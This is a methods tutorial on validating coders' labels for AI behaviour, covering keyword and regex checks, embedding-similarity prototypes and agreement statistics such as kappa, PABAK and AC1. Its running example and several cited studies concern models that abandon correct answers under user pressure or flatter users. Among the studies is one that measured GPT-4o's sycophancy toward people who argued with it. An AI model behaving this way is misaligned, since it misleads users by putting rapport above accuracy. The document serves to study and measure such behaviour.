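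Whether a reply counts as giving in depends on an earlier turn. "It's 8" counts only if the model said 7 earlier. Manipulation can depend on the whole conversation. "I'll be here when you change your mind" may be kind or coercive, depending on what the user has just decided.

Keywords can have low precision for a behaviour such as gossip, which Hua and colleagues defined as evaluative talk about someone absent from the conversation. They studied posts on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, and PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for people. An LLM judge read 1,500 random posts from each and found gossip in 2.5 percent on Moltbook and 35.4 percent on PTT. To collect more examples from Moltbook, they also used keywords to build two pools of posts, one about the agents' human owners and one evaluating other agents. The judge confirmed gossip in 38 of 399 posts from the first pool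 (9.5 percent precision) and 80 of 400 from the second (20.0 percent).

The pools still had a much higher share of gossip than the random posts, so the keywords helped to find candidates. Keywords could not label the candidates, because the definition of gossip depends on whether the writer evaluates someone and whether that person is absent. Criticism addressed to its target can use the same words, but it is confrontation rather than gossip. The precision figures are approximate. On a sample of 100 posts, the judge's kappa was 0.74 with one human annotator and 0.44 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53.

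The keywords were less precise for owners than for agents, which also distorted the comparison between the two. They matched 4.66 posts as gossip about owners for every one about other agents. After correcting for precision, Hua and colleagues estimated the ratio at about 2.2. Counts of regex hits for models A and B would need the same correction if one model more often apologised without giving in.

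### When agreement is built into the pattern

If the researcher writes the regex from typical phrases in the 40 replies that the coder marked, it will match most of those replies. In the extreme case, the researcher could copy one long phrase from each marked reply. The regex would then match all 40 and probably none of the other 160, even if the coder had chosen the 40 at random, so the researcher would learn nothing about the labels from the agreement. Writing the regex from other transcripts avoids this.

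A similar circularity arises when a model was trained using the regex. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to refuse questions about selected topics, reports that its refusal regex matched human judgement in over 95 percent of sampled training outputs. But the regex also helped shape those refusals during training, so the model may have learned the wording that the regex matches. The figure may not hold for a model trained without the regex.

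Hua and colleagues coded what kind of evidence each piece of gossip offered. Their keywords included "receipts", so the pools could contain too many posts that cite documents. They therefore repeated the comparison on posts from the random sample. Quotation and documents were still more common than first-hand accounts, at 36.4 percent compared with 9.1 percent, but there were only 22 cases. They checked a different set of labels against tags that PTT users add to their own comments to mark them as approving or booing, so this check did not depend on words the researchers had chosen. With the tags hidden, the LLM coder labelled 52.0 percent of the booing comments as challenging the original post, compared with 21.1 percent of the approving ones.

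A pattern can also match words that the model is repeating from the user's message. If the user in the invented study asks "Is this my mistake or yours?", the reply "It isn't my mistake, the answer is 7" produces a false hit. Davis and colleagues describe a related problem they call direct copying, where a refusal restates a request in detail without fulfilling it. They use an LLM to extract only what the reply provides. A regex cannot do that, but the researcher can run the pattern on the users' messages first and remove or separately count any phrase that appears there. Both models should also receive the same objections. Otherwise A could get more hits than B only because its users said "sorry" more often.

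## Building an embedding-similarity check

The regex in the invented study misses "Looking at it again, 8 does fit better" because the reply contains none of the listed phrases. A similarity check compares the reply's embedding with that of a typical case of giving in, so it might catch the reply without anyone having to guess its wording. The similarity score is harder to inspect than a regex match because it doesn't show which words produced it.

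### From a reply to a score

A sentence encoder is the neural network that computes an embedding. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that also depends on the tokens around it. It then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them (mean pooling). Developers train sentence encoders on pairs of texts so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces vectors of 384 numbers.

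Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The sum on top is the dot product. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Take three short invented vectors: u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1 (for u, √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1), so only the dot product matters:

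cos(u, v) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

cos(u, w) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

If u represented a typical case of giving in, a reply with vector v would match it much better than a reply with vector w.

Many programs rescale vectors to length 1 before comparing them. This doesn't change the cosine of two vectors, because the formula already divides by their lengths. It does matter when averaging several vectors, because longer vectors would otherwise count for more.

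Whether the angle means anything depends on how developers trained the encoder. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary when training fixes only the dot products. For example, a film recommender might learn one vector per user and one per film. Doubling the third number in every film's vector and halving it in every user's leaves the dot products between users and films, and therefore the recommendations, unchanged, but it changes the cosines between films. If u and w were films, w would become (0, 0.6, 1.6), and cos(u, w) would fall from 0.48 to 0.28.

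*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the problem but limits it to models trained on dot products whose vectors are later compared by angle. Models that keep their vectors at length 1 during training don't have it. The researcher should therefore choose an encoder trained for cosine comparison, because rescaling a dot-product model's vectors after training does not fix the problem.

Encoders also accept only a limited number of tokens, and the software usually drops the rest without a warning. One analysis in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) used a limit of 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words. If a model explains its reasoning for 300 words and concedes in the last line, an encoder with that limit never receives the concession. The researcher should count how many replies from each model exceed the limit, because truncation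 will affect model A more than model B if A's replies are longer.

### Choosing a prototype

The prototype is the text or averaged embedding that represents the category. One candidate is the codebook's definition, which does not depend on how the coder labelled the 200 replies. However, a definition such as "the reply abandons the correct answer" is not worded like a reply, so its embedding may be closer to a reply that talks about abandoning answers than to "It's 8."

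Each example reply has the right form but also a topic, so the vector for "You're right, the capital is Sydney" partly represents Australia. Averaging the embeddings of many examples on different topics helps because the topic differences tend to cancel, leaving what the examples share.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, combined a definition with examples. They built a simulator that plays the user in conversations with an AI assistant, and wanted to know how often the simulated users showed each of 16 modes of behaviour, such as seeking information or asking for help with writing. For each mode, they joined its description and up to five example turns into a single text and embedded it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Each user turn then received the label of the nearest prototype:

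label(turn) = the mode m with the largest cos(turn, prototype of m)

This rule has no threshold, so every turn gets a label, however poor its best match. Two of the 16 modes are fallbacks, which may absorb some of the poor matches. The simulator chose an intended mode for most turns, but these choices weren't saved with the generated conversations, so they can't be compared with the nearest-prototype labels. Human annotators approved 98 percent of a sample of 1,240 conversations, but they were judging coherence and consistency, not whether the mode labels were right. The resulting chart of user behaviour is a reasonable rough description, with an unknown error rate.

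The invented study has only one category, giving in. The researcher could count a reply as giving in when its similarity to a single prototype reaches a threshold, but the count would then depend on the threshold. Alternatively, the researcher could write a second prototype for keeping the answer and assign each reply to the nearer of the two. For the question whose answer is 7, the prototypes might be "You're right, it's 8" and "I still get 7". Both concern the same question, so a shared topic raises both scores by a similar amount and affects the comparison less. However, a reply that only asks the user to clarify the question still gets one of the two labels.

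### Prototypes built from the coder's own labels

The researcher could also average the embeddings of the 40 replies the coder marked. The resulting prototype resembles real replies and covers many topics, but it makes the check circular because the program compares each of the 40 replies with an average that includes it.

The effect can be large. Suppose that the coder marked 40 replies at random, and that any two of the 200 replies have a cosine of exactly 0.1. The labels then contain no information about the replies. If every vector has length 1, the squared length of the average of the 40 is

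(40 × 1 + 40 × 39 × 0.1) / 40² = 0.1225

and its length is 0.35. The dot product of a marked reply with the average is (1 + 39 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.1225, so its cosine is 0.1225 / 0.35 = 0.35. The dot product of an unmarked reply with the average is 0.1, so its cosine is 0.1 / 0.35, or about 0.29. A threshold of 0.32 would reproduce all 200 of the coder's random labels.

Real replies differ from one another much more unevenly, so the separation would be messier, but the bias would still favour the coder. The bias grows as the number of marked replies falls. With five, the two cosines would be 0.53 and 0.19.

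Scoring held-out replies removes this part of the circularity. The researcher splits the 200 replies into five groups of 40, builds the prototype from the marked replies in four groups, and scores the replies in the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every reply a score from a prototype that doesn't contain it. In the example with random labels, marked and unmarked replies in the same group would then get identical scores. All replies to one question should go into the same group, because otherwise the prototype could match a held-out reply through the wording of the question.

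Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. They used language models to derive each codebook from one set of records of AI agents at work, then used a different set to test whether the codebook helped predict which agents would fail.

The coder's habits affect the held-out labels too. If the coder treated every apology as giving in, the prototype would be an average apology whichever replies went into it, and the held-out apologies would match it. Agreement on held-out replies is evidence that the coder followed some pattern consistently, but that pattern may not be giving in. A prototype built from replies labelled by another person would be a stronger test.

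### What counts as a high score

With some encoders, two unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Liu and Shu drew random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit and embedded them with three encoders. The average cosine was 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE-base and 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, which its developers never trained for sentence similarity. A score of 0.6 would therefore be far above average with all-mpnet-base-v2, slightly above average with BGE-base and far below average with DeBERTa-v3.

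The averages are high because many encoders produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the scores of several encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. The scores still rose with the human ratings, so their order is informative even when their size is misleading. Because the ranges differ between encoders, a threshold borrowed from a study that used a different encoder is close to meaningless.

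Researchers sometimes spread out the scores by subtracting the average vector from every vector and rescaling the results to length 1. Liu and Shu warn that this can reverse a real effect. A baseline is safer because it leaves the scores unchanged and provides something to compare them with.

Lu and colleagues offer a good example of a baseline. They worried that one instruction in their procedure, which told the model to merge new categories into existing ones where possible, was determining the codebooks. They changed the instruction, reran the later stages and compared the new codebook with the original. The cosine was 0.957, which by itself could mean almost anything. They had two figures to set beside it:

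| Codebooks compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Original and changed instruction | 0.957 |
| Repeated runs with the same settings (mean) | 0.923 |
| Unrelated codebooks (median of 594 pairs) | 0.791 |

The changed instruction thus made no more difference than running the procedure again. The score is higher than for repeated runs, probably because the rerun used material that had already been through the first stage of coding, while the repeated runs started from different records. "Unrelated" is slightly loose, since some of those pairs came from the same set of tasks and differed only in which language model coded them. Cosines for the unrelated pairs ranged from 0.57 to 0.94, so at least one pair scored above 0.923. Lu and colleagues used the 95th percentile, 0.901, as their cutoff for high similarity.

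In the invented study, the natural baseline is the similarity of the 160 unmarked replies to the same prototype. If the marked replies score only slightly higher on average, the researcher can shuffle the coder's labels thousands of times and count how often a difference at least that large appears. If the prototype was built from the labels, the researcher has to rebuild it after every shuffle.

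Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a similarity score reflects more than chance. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) had a researcher and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately analyse interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. The study measured how closely the two sets of passage groupings matched, using a score that is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical groupings. The main themes scored 0.231, while 100,000 random shuffles of the model's labels gave scores centred on zero, so the groupings overlapped modestly but more than chance would explain.

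They also embedded the names of the researcher's and the model's labels for each passage with all-mpnet-base-v2 and computed the cosine similarity between them. They describe the similarity as moderate, but this is hard to assess because they don't report the similarity expected by chance. They could have estimated it by pairing each of the researcher's labels with the model's label for a different passage.

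A high cosine also did not mean that the model had labelled a passage well. In the most similar pair, at 0.639, the researcher wrote "Concern over ableism and other biases" and the model wrote "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". One of the paper's authors rated this pair a high risk for bias or marginalisation, because the student had named ableism and the model's label left it out. The least similar pair, "Breaks it down" and "Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety", had a cosine of 0.042 but was rated only a medium risk. Its two labels described different parts of what the student had said, and we cannot tell this apart from a mistake using the cosine between labels. These ratings cover six passages and come from one person, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

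### Topic and conduct

Embeddings represent what a text is about more reliably than what its writer is doing. In *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025), Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested this on online debates. For each debate, a language model wrote one new conversation that unfolded in the same way and another that unfolded like a debate with a different outcome. A good measure of conduct should score the first as more similar to the original, which would happen half the time by chance.

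Jung and colleagues compared cosine similarity with their own measure, ConDynS. ConDynS uses a language model to list what the speakers do in one conversation, such as conceding or turning sarcastic, and then looks for the same actions in the same order in the other conversation.

| Measure | Same topic | Different topic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of full transcripts | 52% | 50% | 2% |
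| Cosine of summaries that leave out the topic | 66% | 74% | 66% |
| ConDynS | 92% | 94% | 86% |

On full transcripts, cosine similarity was no better than guessing in the first two conditions and nearly always wrong in the condition the paper labels adversarial. A measure that ignored conduct would have been right about half the time, so something else, presumably topic, must have made the wrong conversation look more similar.

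A language model wrote the test conversations, which were much longer than one reply, so the figures may not carry over to the invented study. Jung and colleagues did avoid one source of circularity by generating the conversations from human-written summaries, since ConDynS itself relies on machine-written ones.

Replacing the transcripts with summaries improved the cosine scores. The researcher in the invented study could similarly summarise what each reply does, but writing a summary such as "the model withdraws its answer" already involves coding the reply. Comparing replies only with prototypes for the same question, as with the pair about 7 and 8, would be a more independent check.

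### Negation and reversed answers

Whether a reply gives in often depends on a word or two. "The answer is 8, not 7" and "The answer is 7, not 8" contain the same words, so an encoder may give them nearly the same vector.

Cao tested encoders on a related problem, negation. BGE-base gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with its own negation. Eight of the nine encoders tried on this example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Across a large set of sentence pairs, the results depended on how similar people had rated the two sentences. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in about 52 percent of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, this fell to about 23 percent.

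Other papers report the same pattern. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer was almost as similar to its own negation as to the conclusion being graded. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the pattern in encoders that match text with audio recordings, where the negated version of a query for a sound was at least as close to the original query as to its own paraphrase.

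*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that encoders are entirely unable to represent negation. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but change nearly all the words when they paraphrase it. In the paper's material, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6 percent. A test that compares reversals with paraphrases therefore confounds differences in meaning with differences in wording.

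Frias also built a set in which the reversals and paraphrases shared equal amounts of wording with the original. On this set, the two strongest encoders, from the BGE and mxbai families, ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). Other encoders did worse, and the one in the commercial software Frias was auditing was near chance. The set has only 10 pairs of each kind per task and one annotator, but the results suggest that good encoders do capture a reversal and that differences in wording usually mask it.

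Replies from real models do not come with matched wording, so the failure remains in practice. The audited software was supposed to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it let through all 56 of them. One had changed from withholding a study drug to administering it, and still scored 0.96. Frias tried to repair the check with a rule that also used word overlap, fitted it on the set with matched wording, and tested it unchanged on two other sets of examples. The rule scored 0.750 on the first and 0.533 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing. The second set was written in a separate session without access to any of the other material. A researcher who tests a similarity check only on their own examples could easily overestimate how well it works.

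*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains all-mpnet-base-v2 further on examples of negation and hedging. Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the vector dimensions that help separate negations from paraphrases, which improved results on negation tests. Either method might help with "8, not 7". But good results on negation tests are not enough, because a reply can also give in without any negation, as "It's 8" does.

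### Long replies

Averaging many tokens into one vector dilutes each of them. If a reply has 20 sentences of similar length and concedes in the last one, that sentence contributes about a twentieth of the average. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the vectors of long texts become hard to tell apart mainly because the texts change subject, and less because of length itself. A long reply to an objection often changes subject, from an apology to a derivation to an offer of further help.

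Length can also create a false difference between groups. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another changed much less. Liu and Shu found that this difference was mostly an effect of length. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of writer or date, 81 percent of the difference remained.

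They also cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE-base. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. This doesn't contradict *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, because the longer versions also had more room to change subject.

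In the invented study, if A writes longer replies than B, A's replies could score closer to the prototype just because they are longer. The researcher can use both of Liu and Shu's remedies. One is to replace each reply with a random reply of similar length from either model and see how much of the gap in similarity scores remains. Any remaining gap is due to length. The other is to compare A with B only within bands of similar length and then average the results.

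Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score avoids the dilution, but it gives long replies more chances to score high by accident. The highest score can also come from a sentence where the model only repeats the user's claim.

### Choosing an encoder

The encoders that Liu and Shu and Frias tested have different strengths. BGE distinguished reversals well but was sensitive to length, while all-mpnet-base-v2 was nearly unaffected by it. General rankings of encoders are a poor guide because, as Cao points out, popular benchmarks emphasize finding and grouping texts by topic.

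A small trial on the actual task is more useful. The researcher can take replies from outside the 200, ideally written by someone else, and pair each reply that gives in with one that holds firm in similar words and at similar length. An encoder shouldn't be used to check the coder's labels unless it scores the right reply in each pair closer to the prototype. The researcher should use this trial to choose the encoder before seeing how well it agrees with the coder, because trying five encoders and reporting the one with the highest agreement would be another way of inflating the agreement.

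Embeddings can also show in advance which categories will be hard for a check to separate. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* measured the similarity between codes in a codebook of 12 kinds of question that medical students asked a simulated patient. The average cosine was 0.857. Questions that test a hypothesis about the cause of an illness, such as whether the pain gets worse on the stairs, were close to questions about the details of a symptom, and LLM coders often confused the two.

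The distances between codes only partly matched the LLM coders' confusions. The LLM coders also mistook these hypothesis-testing questions for routine background questions, which the paper does not list among the nearest codes. The paper suggests that models overuse broad categories, and "routine background question" is a very broad one. In a second codebook, the codes for why a student asks a question were well separated in the embeddings, but the LLM coders still agreed only modestly with the human labels on some of them. For questions that coordinate joint work, the kappas were 0.39 to 0.59.

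In the invented study, the researcher would likewise compute the cosine similarity between the prototypes for giving in and for keeping the answer. If it is close to 1, small differences in wording or length will determine which prototype a reply is nearer to, and the check will be of little use for evaluating the coder's labels. A lower value is encouraging, but the researcher still has to show on labelled replies that the check separates the two behaviours.

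## Measuring agreement between the coder and the checks

A finished check gives a yes or a no for every reply, so the researcher can count how often its answer matches the coder's label. Suppose the regex in the invented study matches 44 of the 200 replies, including 24 of the 40 that the coder marked as giving in. These counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Regex: yes | Regex: no | Total |
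|---|---|---|---|
| Coder: yes | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Coder: no | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

### Percent agreement

The coder and the regex give the same label to 164 of the 200 replies (24 + 140), so percent agreement is 82 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from about 76 to 87 percent. It shows how much the figure could plausibly change if the researcher collected another 200 replies in the same way.

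A check that labels every reply "no" would agree with the coder on 80 percent of replies. Compared with that check, the regex gains 24 agreements and loses 20, a net gain of four.

Precision and recall against the coder's labels are more informative here, because they leave out the 140 replies that neither source marked. Precision is 24/44, or 55 percent, and recall is 24/40, or 60 percent. The 82 percent agreement figure alone doesn't show that the coder rejected almost half of the regex's matches.

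### Three corrections for chance

Several coefficients try to remove the agreement that two sources would reach by luck. Many of them, as Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out, have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The coefficients differ in what they count as chance.

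For kappa, chance agreement is the share of replies on which the coder and the regex would agree if each kept its own rate of yes labels but the labels were assigned at random. The coder labels 20 percent of the replies yes, and the regex matches 22 percent. By chance, both labels would be yes on 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of the replies and no on 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624.

chance agreement = 0.044 + 0.624 = 0.668

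kappa = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5 for every yes-or-no label, which assumes that a source with no information would choose yes or no with equal probability.

PABAK = (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64

PABAK is therefore percent agreement on another scale and adds no information to it.

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the idea that coders guess on only some of the units and that a guess produces agreement half the time. The formula estimates the share of guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two yes rates, here 0.21. This share is 1 when yes and no are equally common and approaches 0 as either becomes rare.

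chance agreement = ½ × 4 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.332

AC1 = (0.82 − 0.332) / (1 − 0.332) = 0.73

The same four counts give agreement values of 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the coefficient. When one label dominates, the estimate of chance agreement rises under kappa and falls under AC1, so the two coefficients diverge for behaviours that are rare or nearly universal.

### Why kappa falls at the extremes

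Menzner and Leidner describe a simple model that isolates the effect. Two coders label the same units, and each independently gets 10 percent of them wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, however common the behaviour is. The regex's figure is also 82 percent, but this is a coincidence. The table applies their formulas at three levels of prevalence, the share of units in which the behaviour occurs.

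| True prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Share of one coder's yes marks that the other coder shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 36% |

Kappa falls even though the coders are equally accurate in every row. With 1,000 units and a prevalence of 5 percent, each coder correctly marks 45 of the 50 real cases but also wrongly marks 95 of the other 950. Most of the yes marks are therefore mistakes, and the two coders rarely make the same mistakes. They still agree on 82 percent of the units because both mark so many of them no. A behaviour found in 95 percent of units gives the same three coefficients as one found in 5 percent, because yes and no swap places.

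So the fall in kappa reflects a real loss, since a yes mark is weaker evidence of what another coder would say. But kappa also becomes unstable when one rating dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, explains that chance agreement then comes close to observed agreement, and small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero. This made kappa hard to interpret on most of the paper's rating scales, but not on a measure whose values were well spread out, where two weighted versions of kappa were 0.91 and 0.85.

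### A kappa of zero with one disagreement

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. In the study, 452 people talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded each transcript for six rhetorical techniques, for sycophancy (protecting rapport with the user instead of genuinely challenging them) and for whether GPT-4o engaged with the user's reasons. To test the judge, the primary researcher coded 19 transcripts by hand. The results for four of the eight codes follow.

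| Code | Researcher: yes | Judge: yes | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (enthusiastic praise for the user's insight) | 18 | 19 | 94.7% | 0.00 | 0.895 |
| Sycophancy | 18 | 17 | 94.7% | 0.64 | 0.895 |
| Evidence (facts or examples the user had not mentioned) | 17 | 18 | 84.2% | −0.08 | 0.684 |
| Pivoting (evading an argument by changing the subject) | 3 | 1 | 89.5% | 0.46 | 0.789 |

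The judge and the researcher disagreed about one of the 19 transcripts on validation and one on sycophancy. For validation, it was the only transcript the researcher coded as "absent". The judge coded all 19 as "present", so chance agreement was also 18/19 and kappa was zero. For sycophancy, the judge coded two transcripts as "absent" and the researcher agreed about one of them, which raised kappa to 0.64.

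A second team member then coded the same 19 transcripts and marked them all as sycophantic. These labels differed from the first researcher's on one transcript, but kappa with the unchanged judge labels dropped from 0.64 to 0.00.

Frantzi and colleagues attribute the zeros to a lack of variation in the labels rather than inconsistent coding. That is fair, but the lack of variation also means that the test can't show whether the judge recognises when a behaviour is absent. This matters because they report sycophancy in 98.2 percent of conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned stance and in about 87 percent where it had one. That difference comes entirely from how many conversations the judge coded as not sycophantic, and the first researcher found only one such transcript in the test, while the second found none.

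### Which coefficient misleads more

Researchers who distrust kappa are concerned about cases like validation. One disagreement in 19 suggests that the labels are decent, but a reader who sees only a kappa of 0.00 may conclude that they are worthless. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators checked samples of a pipeline's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose the dominant label every time. The paper reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1, but relies on percent agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. *RupeeBias* (2026) tests language models for bias in financial guidance in India. Its validators found nearly all of the translations acceptable, so the paper treats kappa as uninformative and reports only PABAK.

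However, PABAK and AC1 can be well above zero even when annotators agree only by chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and said yes at random 20 percent of the time. Their version of kappa, which pools the annotators' yes rates, averaged −0.007, while PABAK averaged 0.359 and AC1 0.529. They don't consider this a fault in either coefficient, because zero means something different in each. They cite an argument by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured rather than fixing a problem with kappa.

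The useless check from the start of this section labels every reply "no", yet it matches the invented coder's labels on 80 percent of replies.

| Check | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 82% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Always "no" | 80% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 rates a check that finds none of the 40 marked replies above one that finds 24 of them. This may be acceptable for measuring whether two careful people handled an easy task alike, but not for using the check as evidence for the coder's yes marks, because a check that never returns a yes supports none of them. Kappa is the safer main coefficient for this purpose, provided that the reader can see the counts behind it. The counts show when a kappa of zero comes from one disputed transcript, which means the test had too few cases.

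Reporting all three is also reasonable, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) does when comparing human decisions with a model's predictions. The chance term in AC1 depends on how often each source uses each label, because p in the formula is the average of the two yes rates. The paper incorrectly describes the term as independent of those frequencies. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance. In the invented study, a researcher who chose after seeing the results could raise the main coefficient from 0.46 to 0.73 without changing a label.

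### One figure for each category

Averaging over categories hides the ones with weak agreement. Frantzi and colleagues report average agreement of 92.1 percent (140 of 152 judgements) between the judge and the first researcher across the eight codes. A judge that read none of the transcripts and always gave the researcher's more common answer for each code would have matched 138, or 90.8 percent.

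The average also doesn't show how much agreement on pivoting depended on which person the judge was compared with. The first researcher found pivoting in three transcripts, and the judge found it in only one of them. The second coder found it in that same transcript and no others, agreeing perfectly with the judge. Kappa for the judge's labels was therefore 0.46 with the first researcher and 1.00 with the second coder. Pivoting is one of the codes that separate the study's conditions most clearly. The judge found it in 55 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, and in 21 to 27 percent of the others. Readers need the agreement figures for pivoting itself to judge how far to trust that difference.

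The invented study has one category, but the researcher should still make a separate table for each model. The 36 disagreements might be spread evenly over models A and B, or nearly all of the regex's 20 extra matches might come from A. The overall kappa would be 0.46 in both cases.

### When a reply can have several labels

Many codebooks let the coder give one reply several labels at once, such as "apologises" and "asks for clarification". The simplest approach is to treat every label as its own yes-or-no question and make a table for each. If the researcher also wants one overall figure, Menzner and Leidner show that the pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate labels:

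pooled coefficient = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here k is the coefficient for a label and w is 1 minus its chance agreement. For kappa with pooled yes rates, w is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at a yes rate of 50 percent and 0.095 at 5 percent. The rare label therefore counts about a fifth as much as the common one, so a pooled kappa can look fine even if the study is about a rare behaviour and the coding of that behaviour is poor. Under AC1 the rare label counts more than the common one, and under PABAK they count equally.

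The length of the codebook also affects measured agreement, because two coders who both leave a label off are counted as agreeing on it. In a worked example, Menzner and Leidner had three annotators label four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. The annotators never used 20 of the types.

| Labels counted | Agreement | Kappa (pooled yes rates) | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 91.4% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
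| The 11 that someone used | 75.8% | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

So a researcher could raise AC1 from 0.65 to 0.90 by adding types of bias that no sentence contains. Kappa doesn't change, because a label that nobody uses has a weight of zero. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, as Menzner and Leidner say, but the arithmetic is the same for a larger set. Whether shared omissions should count as agreement depends on whether the coders considered every label for every unit. The program runs every regex pattern on every reply, but a tired person with a list of 31 codes may not consider them all.

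Another option is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. For one sentence, the first annotator chose three types of bias and the third annotator chose only one of those three. They agree on 29 of 31 yes-or-no decisions, or 94 percent, but their Jaccard index is 1/3. The Jaccard index does not correct for chance, so it should supplement the separate tables.

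### Samples with extra rare cases

When a behaviour is rare, a random sample may contain almost none of it, so researchers often add replies that seem to show it. This tests the rare cases better, but it changes the agreement figures.

Suppose the researcher in the invented study compares the coder with the regex on only 80 replies, all 40 that the coder marked and a random 40 of the other 160. (Running a regex on every reply takes almost no effort, so this shortcut makes sense only for a check that needs a person's time.) On average, the regex would match 5 of the 40 unmarked replies in this sample.

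| | All 200 replies | Sample of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's yes rate | 20% | 50% |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 74% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PABAK | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| AC1 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 55% | 83% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |

The labels and the regex are the same in both columns. Precision rises because the sample leaves out three-quarters of the replies that could produce a false hit. If the researcher had instead sampled by the regex's matches, precision would have stayed at 55 percent and recall would have looked too high. The researcher can correct for the sampling by counting each of the 40 sampled unmarked replies four times, which restores the original table on average.

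Kappa hardly changed in this case, but it can change a lot. For the two coders who each get 10 percent wrong, kappa is 0.25 when 5 percent of units show the behaviour and 0.64 when half do.

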